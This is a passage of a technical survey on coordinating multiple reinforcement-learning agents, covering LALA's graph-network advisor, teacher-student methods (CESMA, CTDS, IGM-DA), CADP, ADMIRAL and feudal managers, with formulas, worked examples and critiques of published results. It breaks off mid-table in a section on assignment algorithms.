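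Most of the advantage that Gemma 4 12B, the best model, had over the greedy method came from its initial rankings. With those rankings, even the fixed rule was about two steps faster than the greedy method, and letting the model resolve the conflicts saved only another 0.28 steps. Qwen2.5-VL's copies agreed on 95.9% of conflicts, but its rankings produced 1,497 of them, more than twice as many as either Gemma model's. Both Llama models did worse than the greedy method.

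The high agreement rates are largely due to the set-up. All agents in a team used the same model at temperature 0, where it chooses its most likely output instead of sampling. Their prompts were identical except for the line that told each copy which agent it was answering for. With identical prompts, the copies would have agreed almost every time, however poor their reasoning. A model that always named the first agent on the list would also score 100%. The agreement rate therefore mainly measures whether that one line changes the model's answer. Even so, copies of the Llama models often disagreed. Llama 3.1's copies agreed in 60.6% of conflicts, not far above the roughly 43% that random nominations would have produced.

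Using identical copies of a model can't explain why the Gemma agents made good choices. Sinishaw and colleagues scored each outcome from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, with 0 for a game-theoretic reference point, and Gemma 4 12B averaged 0.98. But the prompt listed the payoff of each unanimous choice. If one choice had the highest payoff, any agent that looked for the maximum would find it, and even different models could agree. If several choices tied, the agents had to break the tie the same way, which identical copies are likely to do. The published results don't separate these cases, and the experiment did not mix models or raise the temperature. Listing the candidates in a different order for each agent would also show how much the agreement depends on the shared list.

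## A central advisor that learns to resolve conflicts during training

Agents that resolve conflicts while acting must be able to communicate whenever a conflict arises. A central advisor resolves conflicts during training instead. It sees what each agent is inclined to choose and proposes choices with fewer conflicts, and the agents learn to make similar choices. After training, the designer removes the advisor, and each agent acts on its own observations.

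Jin and colleagues built such a system, Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice (LALA), for the navigation task in which each agent must reach a different target. The conference version, *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2022), explains that the advisor itself has to learn because expert demonstrations for agents to imitate rarely exist for complex team tasks, and agents that advise one another lack an overview of the team.

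An advisor can also give more specific guidance than a central critic. If two agents choose target A, COMA's critic gives both the same incentive to leave, whereas an advisor can assign one to A and the other to B.

### A graph of choices across agents and time

After each episode, LALA arranges all the agents' choices in a graph. Each node stands for one agent at one time step and holds that agent's probabilities for the targets. Edges connect every pair of agents at the same step, because any two of them could choose the same target. Edges also connect each agent to itself one step earlier and one step later. A full 30-step episode with seven agents gives 210 nodes, 630 edges between agents and 203 edges through time. Because LALA builds the graph after the episode ends, its advice for step 10 can use what the agents did at steps 11 and 12.

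The probabilities come from the agents' Q-values:

$$\pi^{\text{agent}}(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

The agents themselves are IBORM learners, which predict their teammates' choices from their movements.

The advisor is a graph network with separate weights for the two kinds of edge, hence its name, DualGCN (dual graph convolutional network). Each layer computes two averages for node $v$: $m_s$ over the other agents at the same step, and $m_t$ over the same agent at neighbouring steps. It then combines them with the node's own numbers $h_v$:

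$$h_v^{k} = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_k\,[\,h_v^{k-1},\; S_k m_s + T_k m_t\,]\bigr)$$

$W_k$, $S_k$ and $T_k$ are learned matrices, the square brackets join two lists into one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the advisor turns each node's numbers into probabilities, which are the advice.

For example, such a layer could resolve a conflict between two agents that both prefer action A to action B. Agent 1 chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and agent 2 chooses A with 0.6 and B with 0.4. Suppose the layer subtracts the teammate's probabilities from the agent's own and multiplies the result by ten. Agent 1 gets 2 for A and −2 for B, and agent 2 gets −2 for A and 2 for B. After ReLU and conversion to probabilities, the advice favors A for agent 1 and B for agent 2, each with probability 0.88.

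If both agents had started with the same probabilities, the differences would have been zero and the advice would have been 50% for each target. In general, because all nodes share the same weights, two agents with identical probabilities throughout the relevant steps always receive identical advice. The advisor therefore needs an existing difference to enlarge, which in navigation usually comes from the agents' different positions.

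The averages also lose information. In a team of ten, the other nine agents may give target A an average probability of 0.11 because one of them is certain to take it or because all nine are undecided. A single layer can't distinguish these cases, even though an agent should avoid A only in the first.

### The three costs

The advisor learns by minimising a cost with three parts:

$$L_{\text{advisor}} = \sum_v \Bigl[\sum_{u \in N_t(v)} -\log \sigma(\pi_v \cdot \pi_u) + \sum_{w \in N_s(v)} -\log \sigma(-\pi_v \cdot \pi_w) + I_v\, \text{JSD}(\pi_v \,\|\, \pi_v^{\text{agent}})\Bigr]$$

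In this formula, $\pi_v$ is the advice for node $v$, $N_t(v)$ contains the same agent's neighbouring steps, and $N_s(v)$ contains the other agents at the same step. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product $\pi_v \cdot \pi_w$ is the probability that targets drawn independently from $\pi_v$ and $\pi_w$ are the same. When both pieces of advice are certain, the product is 1 if their targets match and 0 if they differ.

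| | Same target | Different targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuity cost: one agent, neighbouring steps** | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| **Conflict cost: two agents, same step** | 1.31 | 0.69 |

The continuity cost discourages an agent from changing its target, and the conflict cost discourages two agents from sharing one. Together, they favour an agent giving way permanently over making a brief detour. Separating two agents for one step saves 0.62, but if one of them has to switch away and back, the two changes add 0.38 each, or 0.76 in total. The saving exceeds this amount when the separation lasts two steps or more.

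Unlike these two costs, the third determines which agent should give way, by letting the most confident agent keep its choice. The label $I_v$ is 1 if an agent gives its favourite target a higher probability than any teammate does, and 0 otherwise. In the example, both agents favour A, agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with 0.6, so the label is 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. Several agents can have a label of 1 if they favour different targets.

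When an agent has the label, the advisor incurs a penalty for departing from that agent's own probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures this departure, from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.69 for no overlap. Sending agent 1 to A with certainty incurs a penalty of 0.07, and sending it to B incurs 0.42. Agent 2 has no label, so the advisor can move it without this penalty. Sending agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B therefore has a lower total penalty than the reverse, although the conflict penalty is 0.69 either way.

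If the two agents are equally confident about the same target, neither gets the label. In STAT, the task-picking environment where the nearest agent keeps a contested task, Cardei and colleagues instead break exact ties by agent number.

### Learning to resemble the advice

LALA passes on the advice through adversarial learning rather than the simplest method, which would be to make each agent copy the advice in every situation. In adversarial learning, one network learns to produce something and another learns to tell it from a reference. The reference is usually fixed, such as a collection of real photographs, but in LALA it is the advice, which keeps changing as the advisor learns.

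Each agent has its own discriminator, a transformer that receives a set of situations, each paired with a list of action probabilities. The situations are the same whether the probabilities come from the agent or the advisor. The discriminator condenses the whole set into one summary and returns $D$, the estimated probability that the set came from the advisor. It learns by minimising

$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\log D(\text{advice}) - \log\bigl(1 - D(\text{agent})\bigr)$$

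The agent learns from the environment's reward and from the discriminator at the same time:

$$L_{\text{agent}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \log\bigl(1 - D(\text{agent})\bigr)$$

The first term is IBORM's ordinary training loss. The second term falls from −0.11 at $D = 0.1$ to −0.69 at $D = 0.5$ as the agent's choices become harder to distinguish from the advice. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this resemblance affects the loss. Unlike agents that only imitate, LALA's agents can therefore use rewards to correct poor advice.

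A weakness of the formula is that an agent learns least from the advice when its choices are easiest to tell apart from it. The second term's training signal, measured at the discriminator's raw score, is proportional to $D$, so it is only a fiftieth as strong at $D = 0.01$ as at $D = 0.5$.

Each discriminator also evaluates only one agent's choices, so it can't directly detect a conflict between teammates. The agents learn to avoid conflicts only because the advice they imitate contains fewer of them. Imitating the advice is feasible in navigation, where every agent observes the relative positions of all targets and teammates. In a task with limited vision, good advice might depend on a teammate the agent can't see, and the agent couldn't reproduce that advice after training.

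### Using the discriminator to improve the advisor

The discriminator also helps to train the advisor, through an extra term in the advisor's cost:

$$L_{\text{boost}} = L_{\text{advisor}} - \mu \sum_i \log D(\text{advice}_i)$$

As the agents learn to resemble the advisor, it learns to remain distinguishable from them. Jin and colleagues reason that the advice is better coordinated than the agents' choices, so a higher $D$ indicates a bigger advantage. They compare this to taking the better of two policies and building on its strengths.

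But $D$ measures how recognisable the advice is, not necessarily how good it is. Converting Q-values to probabilities leaves agents undecided when the values are close. Two actions whose values differ by one time penalty, 1/15, get probabilities of 52% and 48%. If the advice for such situations is nearly certain, a discriminator could recognise it by its certainty alone. The extra term would then make the advice more decisive without improving it.

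*Drifting, Discriminating, and Directioning for Action Coordination in Higher-dimensional Action Space* (2026) also uses a discriminator in both directions, to coordinate the separate dimensions of an action. Its discriminator compares actions before and after a network adjusts them. Training pushes the unadjusted actions to resemble the adjusted ones, and the adjusted ones to remain different. A balancing factor keeps one side from dominating. The similarity suggests the idea may be useful beyond LALA, but the paper doesn't test it on conflicts between agents.

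LALA trains all its networks together. During an episode, it repeatedly samples past situations, compares the agents' probabilities with the advice, and updates the discriminators and agents. After the episode, it adds a new graph of the agents' choices to its records and updates the advisor.

### Results with seven and ten agents

Jin and colleagues tested LALA in a 15-by-15-metre square with equal numbers of randomly placed agents and targets. They trained each method for 20,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 more, using three random seeds. They tested teams of seven to ten agents but published success rates only for teams of seven and ten.

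The experiments compared LALA with four other methods. "No advisor boost" leaves out the extra term in the advisor's cost function. "Single pairs" gives the discriminator one situation at a time instead of a set. "Direct distillation" has no discriminator and penalises each agent for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its probabilities and the advice. "No advice" is IBORM alone. Navigation time is the makespan as a share of the 30-step limit, and a failed episode counts as 1.

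| Method | Success, 7 agents (%) | Success, 10 agents (%) | Time, 7 agents | Time, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALA | 93.0 | 75.7 | 0.382 | 0.516 |
| No advisor boost | 89.0 | 52.0 | 0.408 | 0.667 |
| Single pairs | 88.8 | 44.9 | 0.402 | 0.712 |
| Direct distillation | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.392 | 1.000 |
| No advice | 87.4 | 1.5 | 0.414 | 0.990 |

With seven agents, advice raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. With ten, agents without advice almost always failed, while LALA's agents succeeded in about three out of four attempts.

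The improvement in navigation time comes almost entirely from fewer failures. Each failure counts as 1, so its effect can be removed from the averages. Successful episodes with seven agents then take about 10 steps for all five methods. With ten agents, they take about 10.8 steps for LALA and both of its reduced versions. LALA might succeed in harder episodes where the others fail, which could hide a small gain in speed, but the figures provide no evidence that advice led agents to choose shorter routes.

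### How much the results prove

The large gain with ten agents is measured against a baseline, IBORM, that had stopped working. With seven agents, IBORM did about as well after 10,000 episodes in Jin and colleagues' earlier experiments as it did here after twice as many. Its performance collapsed somewhere between seven and ten agents, with the same network sizes and the same replay buffer of only 1,500 entries as in the earlier tests with smaller teams. The advisor may have compensated for settings that were poorly suited to ten agents. It might add only a few points to a better-tuned learner, as it did to IBORM with seven agents.

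The averages over three seeds are also hard to interpret, because the paper's table doesn't show how much the runs differed. If two runs of the version without advisor boost had succeeded 78% of the time and one had collapsed to 0%, the average would be the reported 52%. In that case, the extra term would have made collapse rarer without improving the runs that worked. Three seeds are too few to measure how often a run collapses.

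LALA can also be compared with a fixed rule that sends agent 1 to target 1, agent 2 to target 2 and so on. Under this rule, no two agents would ever share a target. The diagonal of the square is 21.2 metres, so every agent would arrive within 22 steps and the team would always succeed. For uniformly random positions, the average makespan would be roughly 13.5 steps with seven agents and 14 with ten. LALA's averages, including failures, are 11.5 and 15.5 steps, so it is faster than the fixed rule with seven agents but slower with ten. Its successful episodes are faster in both cases, which shows that the agents take distance into account, but with ten agents the failures add more steps to the average than this saves.

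The rule requires agent numbers, which Jin and colleagues don't list among the agents' inputs. Still, it shows that a learned method for this task must avoid duplicates reliably while also keeping the routes short.

### Which parts of LALA matter

Comparisons among the advised methods support the training scheme. All of them use the same kind of advisor and base learner, so the differences come from how advice and training signals pass between the advisor and the learner. With ten agents, removing the advisor boost lowered success by 23.7 points, and comparing single pairs lowered it by 30.8 points. With seven agents, both of these reduced versions did slightly worse than direct distillation.

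Direct distillation failed completely with ten agents, and Jin and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that early advice is poor, and an agent that has to match it in every situation learns less from rewards. A related experiment makes this plausible. In *Promoting Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mutual Help*, Qiu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate the actions their teammates chose for them, but only when this would not greatly reduce the agent's own expected return. Without that condition, imitation slowed early learning. The agents' task was to move as a flock, so the comparison with LALA is indirect.

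The experiments never removed the confidence rule, the edges through time, or any of the three loss terms from the advisor, so they don't show whether agents need this particular advisor. A simpler one that gave conflict-free but otherwise random advice might have worked just as well.

Jin and colleagues varied the advisor's depth and found that two layers worked best. With one layer, the advice contained more conflict and discontinuity, and the agents earned less. One layer already lets every agent's node receive information about all teammates at the same step, so the second layer must help by bringing in teammates' choices at neighbouring steps and letting each node respond to what the first layer computed for the others. Three layers also reduced coordination. Jin and colleagues suggest that repeated averaging makes the nodes too similar, which is a particular problem for a network that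 has to give agents different advice.

### What changes inside the agents

To test whether the advice improved on the agents' own choices, Jin and colleagues measured a "coordination loss", the average continuity cost plus the average conflict cost. For choices made with certainty, it ranges from about 1.0, when agents keep separate targets throughout, to 2.0, when they all share a target and switch at every step. The advice had a lower loss than the agents' own choices, and both improved during training. LALA's advisor also reached a lower loss than the version without the boost. These results confirm that the advisor learned to reduce its costs, but they aren't independent evidence that the costs are the right ones.

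Jin and colleagues also measured how well agents could predict one another. They used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between IBORM's code for a teammate's recent movement and the teammate's true action. If ten targets are equally likely, the mutual information is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ when the code identifies the chosen target perfectly and 0 when the code contains no information about the choice. The estimate rose during training, broadly in step with the reward, and was much higher with LALA than without advice.

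They take this to mean that coordinated advice improves the agents' understanding of one another, which then improves cooperation. The measurements are also consistent with the reverse order. The continuity cost trains agents to keep their targets, and an agent that keeps walking towards the same target is easier to predict. Good coordination could therefore raise the mutual information without any agent becoming better at prediction.

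Jin and colleagues make a similar argument from timing. The advisor's coordination loss levelled off earlier in training than the agents' reward, and they conclude that better advice caused the higher reward. But the advisor is a small network that minimises its loss directly, while the agents must also learn from delayed rewards, so the advisor would probably settle first even if the agents ignored it. The experiment without the advisor boost is better evidence, since it changed only how the advisor learned, and both the advice and the agents' success got worse. Giving agents scrambled advice while leaving everything else unchanged would test the link more directly.

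### No travel distance in the advice

The advisor receives only the agents' probabilities, and none of its three main costs includes distance. Suppose two agents are each four metres from target A, but agent 1 is five metres from target B and agent 2 is twelve. Sending agent 2 to A and agent 1 to B gives a makespan of five steps, and the reverse gives twelve. The conflict cost is 0.69 in both cases.

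The confidence rule could account for distance indirectly. The agents' Q-values include time penalties, so an agent with more to lose by giving up a target may be more confident about it. But the Q-value of choosing B is only the value of taking one step towards B and then acting as usual. An agent that would then return to A loses about two steps at most, however far away B is. Confidence therefore doesn't reliably measure how much an agent would lose by giving way, and early in training it may reflect little more than chance. The discriminators receive positions as input, so the boost term might also pass on some information about distance, though Jin and colleagues don't measure this.

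Other systems explicitly train on the cost of an assignment. *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which several robots search buildings for objects, includes a teacher that is given the objects' locations and computes the assignment with the smallest makespan. A network learns to reproduce that assignment from the robots' observations. *MAGNNET* (2025), a method for allocating tasks to autonomous vehicles, trains agents to reduce the total cost of all assignments. Like LALA, it uses a central component only during training, but this component is a critic that evaluates the team's situation and doesn't propose choices.

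LALA's experiments don't compare it with QMIX, MAPPO or an exact matching algorithm, so they can't show how it ranks against other approaches. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares exact matching with MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, using seven agents and seven targets, but does not test LALA.

### Later work

LALA appears to have no published replication and no later method built directly on it. Jin and colleagues do not link to their code or give values for the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so their experiments are difficult to repeat exactly. They tested LALA only on navigation and planned to try other tasks. They also mention a possible use with robot arms that must not occupy the same position.

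*Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024), a later paper by a team that included two of the researchers who developed LALA, replaces the central advisor with advice among the agents. Each agent learns its own policy and a suggested policy for each teammate, and a penalty keeps agents' actions and the suggestions they receive close to each other. The method addresses a somewhat different problem from LALA, because it is meant for agents with individual, partly conflicting rewards that they don't want to reveal. Its tests include navigation with only three agents on a five-by-five grid, and they don't compare it with LALA. In its basic form, a team of $n$ agents needs $n^2$ policy networks, so a team of ten would need 100, while LALA trained a team of that size with a single shared policy.

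## Other forms of central guidance: teachers, exchanged advice and managers

Other forms of central guidance differ from LALA's advisor in what information the central component receives, what it passes on, and whether it remains in use after training.

| Design | What the central part sees | What it passes to the agents | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor such as LALA | All agents' action probabilities | Better-coordinated probabilities | Not needed |
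| Teacher | All observations, or the full state | Actions or Q-values to copy | Not needed |
| Exchanged advice | All observations | Mixtures of teammates' messages | Not needed |
| Imperfect advisor | The state | A recommended action | Not needed |
| Manager | Facts its workers can't see | A goal for each worker | Still sends goals |

### A central expert that agents copy

Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019), in *CESMA*, first train one controller for the whole team and then teach each agent its own part. The controller, or expert, receives all the agents' observations and returns an action for each agent. It has separate outputs for each agent instead of one output per joint action, so the number of inputs and outputs grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

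The simplest way to copy an expert is to train the agents on recordings of it, but their small errors soon take them into situations that the recordings don't cover. Lin and colleagues therefore use DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in which the agents themselves act and the algorithm stores their observations at every step, together with the actions the expert would have chosen. If an agent drifts into a teammate's path, for example, the data include what the expert would do next. Each agent then learns to predict the expert's action for it from its own observation.

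This kind of expert can also break ties. It has separate outputs for agents 1 and 2, so it can send the agents to different targets even when their positions are symmetric. Each CESMA agent has its own network, so each can learn to go to the target the expert assigns it.

In cooperative navigation with three and six agents, Lin and colleagues report that the expert outperformed the central-critic method MADDPG and that the separate agents matched the expert. In one comparison, the experts needed about 50,000 episodes to reach a return of −350, and the agents needed another 7,000 to exceed −355. MADDPG took between 80,000 and more than 100,000 episodes to reach a similar return. But this was a fairly easy test of imitation, because every agent could see the positions of all landmarks and teammates and lacked only the teammates' velocities.

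### What an agent can't copy

Imitation fails when the expert acts on information that an agent lacks. Suppose targets A and B are ten metres apart and two agents each pick a target once. Agent 1 starts halfway between the targets and can't see agent 2, which is equally likely to start at A or B. The expert sees both agents, so it leaves agent 2 where it is and sends agent 1 five metres to the other target, which completes the task.

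Agent 2 can easily learn to stay put, but agent 1 makes the same observation in both cases, and the expert's label is A half the time and B the other half. Whatever agent 1 learns from these labels, and however much data it has, it ends up at its teammate's target in half of all attempts.

Agents with this limited view would do better if agent 1 always took A and agent 2 always took B. They would never collide, although agent 2 would have to walk ten metres whenever it started at A. The agents can't learn this policy by imitation, because the expert never moves agent 2 away from a target it already occupies.

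In general, agent $i$ can't copy the expert's choice $\pi_i^*$ perfectly if there are two sets of teammates' observations, $o_{-i}$ and $o'_{-i}$, for which

$$\pi_i^*(o_i, o_{-i}) \neq \pi_i^*(o_i, o'_{-i})$$

Lin and colleagues bound the cost $J$ (the negative of the reward) of the best policy $\hat\pi$ that DAgger produces over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

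Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average rate of disagreement with the expert that any set of local policies could achieve on the situations visited in training. In the example it is one half. The published theorem then mistakenly replaces $\epsilon_N$ with a lower bound on the disagreement, which can't limit the cost from above.

Communication removes the problem if an agent receives different messages whenever the expert would choose differently for it. In the example, one bit from agent 2 is enough. CESMA trains such messages by passing the receiver's imitation error back to the sender, much as DIAL does with the Q-learning error. In one test, two or three agents each had a goal that only their teammates could see. They learned to share this information soon after the expert had learned the task, but they had to keep sharing it after training.

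### Teachers and students that learn together

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *CTDS*, train the expert and its imitators at the same time. The teacher is a team of agents with unlimited sight that learns from rewards with VDN, QMIX or QPLEX. The students see only their surroundings and learn to reproduce the teacher's Q-values $\hat Q_i$ for every action:

$$L = \sum_i \sum_a \bigl(\hat Q_i(\hat h_i, a) - Q_i(h_i, a)\bigr)^2$$

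where $\hat h_i$ is the teacher's full history for agent $i$ and $h_i$ is the student's limited one. A squared error is smallest at the average, so the student learns the teacher's values averaged over everything the student can't see. If a free target is worth 1 and an occupied one 0, agent 1 in the example learns a value of 0.5 for both targets, and it still has to guess.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in StarCraft battles where agents could see only two units of distance around them. The table gives win rates in percent over five runs, with QMIX as the learning method.

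| Battle | Ordinary QMIX | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 21.2 | 66.9 | 48.1 |
| 9 marines against 11 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 8.8 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| MMM2 | 20.6 | 80.6 | 28.1 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 69.4 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

The students beat ordinary QMIX in all five battles while using the same information at execution. They kept almost all of the teacher's skill against the zerglings but lost most of the teacher's advantage in MMM2, presumably because its tactics relied on units that the students couldn't see.

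*Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) gives a different reason for separating teacher and student. In ordinary value decomposition, an agent's value function has to cover situations that look alike but call for different actions. This causes an error at every step, and the errors add up because Q-learning bases each estimate on the next step's estimate. The paper's method, IGM-DA, applies Q-learning only to experts that see the global state, so the loss of information enters the value estimate only once, when local learners copy the experts. This argument covers only errors in the estimated values; the learners still choose with incomplete information at every step, so their mistakes can accumulate over an episode.

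The two methods also copy different things. CTDS students copy values, while IGM-DA learners copy the expert's preferred action and so learn how often the expert would choose it. Suppose a robot can't see whether a teammate is coming down an aisle. Entering is worth 10 if the aisle is free, which it is 60% of the time, and −10 otherwise. Waiting is always worth 9. The expert can see the aisle and enters only when it is free. The IGM-DA learner learns that the expert enters 60% of the time, but not how bad a conflict is, so it prefers to enter and gets an average of 2. The CTDS student learns the average values, 2 for entering and 9 for waiting, so it waits.

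IGM-DA nevertheless improved results in StarCraft battles where the agents could not see and knew only their own condition and available actions. It raised QMIX's average win rate across six battles from 47.8% to 68.9%. The win rate barely changed with eight marines on each side, from 98.3% to 99.2%, but rose from 1.9% to 43.9% when three stalkers fought five zealots. The gains were smaller when the agents could see more.

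Like CESMA, IGM-DA trains on situations that the learners themselves reach. When Hong and colleagues used the expert's episodes instead, performance in MMM2 was far worse. CTDS uses the teacher's episodes, which may be another reason for its students' weak result in that battle.

### Advice that agents learn to do without

A teacher that ignores its students' limits may develop tactics they can't carry out. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses no separate teacher. In its method, CADP, the agents exchange messages for most of training and then gradually learn to act without them.

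The exchange uses attention, much as TarMAC does. The weight $c_{ij}$ that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s message $v_j$ depends on how well agent $i$'s query $q_i$ matches agent $j$'s key $k_j$, and the weighted messages add up to $z_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is a scaling constant. The agent's Q-values depend on its own history and on $z_i$. The sum includes the agent's own message, so an agent that gives itself a weight of 1 and every other agent a weight of 0 needs no communication.

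After a set number of training steps, CADP adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards this point:

$$L = L_{\text{TD}} + \alpha \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(c_i \,\|\, e_i)$$

$L_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual Q-learning loss, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and $e_i$ is a list with a 1 for agent $i$ and 0 for all others. The formula can't work as printed, because $D_{\text{KL}}(c_i \,\|\, e_i)$ is infinite whenever an agent gives any weight to a teammate, and attention weights of this kind are never exactly zero. Swapping $c_i$ and $e_i$ changes the penalty to $-\log c_{ii}$, which behaves as Zhou and colleagues describe. It is 1.39 if an agent divides its attention equally among four agents including itself, and 0.01 if it gives itself 99%.

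The agents keep learning from rewards while the penalty takes effect, so they can change their strategy as they lose information. In the example with the hidden teammate, they could in principle switch to fixed targets, which an imitator would never do.

Zhou and colleagues compared CADP with both teacher-student methods, using QMIX as the base for all of them. "Central" agents still exchange messages, while "pruned" agents act alone. The table gives average win rates in percent over five runs.

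| Method | 5 marines against 6 | Corridor | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | Football, 3 against 1 and keeper | Football, counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 43 | 70 | 24 | 58 | 24 |
| IGM-DA teacher | 31 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| IGM-DA student | 54 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| CTDS teacher | 55 | 36 | 69 | 61 | 38 |
| CTDS student | 51 | 34 | 57 | 58 | 33 |
| CADP, central | 68 | 85 | 94 | 77 | 64 |
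| CADP, pruned | 68 | 84 | 93 | 79 | 56 |

Pruning barely reduced the agents' performance in four of the five tasks, and it preserved a complicated tactic. In the battle with stalkers and zealots, the central agents had learned to send one zealot to lure most of the enemy away while the others attacked the rest. Without messages, the same agents at first carried out this tactic badly and lost, but after another 500,000 steps with the penalty they could do it on their own. Blocking messages without such preparation doesn't work as well. When Zhou and colleagues took two methods that learn to send fewer messages and blocked all messages after training, the methods did no better overall than QMIX.

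It is less clear that the advice itself caused the improvement. In football, every player already observes as much as the global state contains, so messages can't fill gaps in what it sees, yet CADP still outperformed QMIX. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that exchanging advice is more powerful than supplying extra observations, but the additional network layers could also have helped. Also, in the battle with stalkers and zealots, the final result was about as good when they applied the penalty from the first training step. They suggest the Q-learning loss dominates early training, in which case the agents may have exchanged useful advice anyway. Comparing CADP with a network of the same size that never exchanges messages would settle the question.

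### Advisors that may be wrong

A teacher's mistakes can pass to its students. Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, allow for this with a method called ADMIRAL, whose agents use advice only to decide what to try. The advisor may be a hand-written rule or an earlier policy. At step $t$, each agent chooses as follows:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the advisor's recommendation} & \text{with probability } \epsilon'_t \\ \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \epsilon_t \\ \text{the action with the highest Q-value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

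The agents learn Q-values from the rewards that follow an action, whoever suggested it, so the value of an advised action falls if it turns out badly. The probability $\epsilon'_t$ declines to about zero on a fixed linear schedule, so the agents don't learn when to trust the advisor. They follow it as often in situations it handles badly as in those it handles well.

The designer can, however, measure the advisor's overall quality first. In a preliminary run, the agents learn what each action is worth if everyone follows the advisor from the next step on. Their total reward $CR$ then sets the starting probability:

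$$\epsilon'_0 = \frac{CR - RCR}{MCR - RCR}$$

$RCR$ is the total with an advisor that recommends random actions, and $MCR$ is the highest possible total. In a small maze, the total was 3,560 with the best of four advisors and 930 with random advice, and the maximum was 3,800. This gives 0.92, which the researchers rounded up to 1.

ADMIRAL's pursuit experiment had eight pursuers and 30 evaders that moved at random on a grid. The advisor was a deep Q-learning policy trained for 1,000 episodes. The agents trained for 1,000 games and at first followed the advisor 80% of the time. In 100 test games without advice, they earned more reward per agent than the advisor did. This was true of both a centralised version and one whose agents acted independently after training.

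Advice therefore doesn't have to limit what agents achieve, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the advice helped. ADMIRAL's agents built on the advisor's 1,000 episodes with episodes of their own, and in training they also used information about teammates' actions, which the advisor's method doesn't use. The agents received individual rewards for encounters and captures, so the scores don't measure how often the pursuers duplicated one another's work.

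Tests in Pommerman, a game where players try to eliminate each other with bombs, measure the effect of advice more directly. Good advisors helped. Agents with a random advisor lost at first but recovered as its influence declined, though recovery took longer the more they had relied on it. Both effects were larger in games between teams of two than in one-on-one games.

### Managers that stay

In a feudal hierarchy, a central manager continues to guide the agents after training. Ahilan and Dayan make one agent the manager, and it sends each worker a goal. The manager's reward comes from the team's task, while each worker's reward depends on its own goal.

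The XOR game illustrates how this can prevent a conflict. Suppose the manager, who also plays, tells the worker that it will receive a reward for action A. The rewards are then as follows, with the manager's first:

| | Worker picks A | Worker picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager picks A** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Manager picks B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the manager names A, the worker does best with A whatever the manager does, so the manager picks B and the team succeeds. If the manager names B, the worker picks B and the manager picks A. The tie disappears because the designer has decided in advance who manages whom.

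Ahilan and Dayan tested a harder task with six landmarks, three of them randomly chosen as targets and the rest decoys. Three workers had to cover the targets. They could see the landmarks and one another, but only the manager, which couldn't move, could see which landmarks were targets. If it had sent each worker to a random landmark, they would have covered all three targets in only one attempt in 36.

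The workers trained first, while the untrained manager sent them to destinations across the map. They had learned to reach any landmark before the manager began to learn, so its instructions had predictable effects. After 150,000 episodes, the team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG's agents. Agents trained with MADDPG or independent learning collided more than four times as often as the team did.

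The hierarchy had several advantages over the other methods. Its designer fixed the meaning of each message in advance, while agents trained with the other methods had to develop a language. The hierarchy penalized only the agents involved in a collision, whereas the other methods penalized every agent. Holding each goal for several steps also mattered. In a related task with one worker and 12 landmarks, a manager that could change the goal at every step did about as well as MADDPG. Repeating each goal even once greatly improved the manager's results, but repeating messages made no difference to MADDPG's.

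The manager also learned to divide the work efficiently. In a version with one fast worker and two slow ones, Ahilan and Dayan placed two targets nearby and one far away. The manager sent the fast worker to the distant target every time, although training had used only random layouts.

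## Combining learning with a matching algorithm

Ahilan and Dayan's manager had to learn not to send two workers to the same target. A matching algorithm prevents this from the start. It takes a score for every agent-target pair and returns the best set of pairs in which no target has more than one agent. The agents then only have to learn the scores.

### The assignment problem

Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi (2024), in *Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems*, write the problem as a sum to maximise:

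$$\max_x \sum_i \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every agent } i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every target } j$$

Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the score for sending agent $i$ to target $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent gets that target and 0 otherwise. Each agent gets exactly one target, and each target gets at most one agent.

Suppose three agents have to travel these distances, in metres:

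| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
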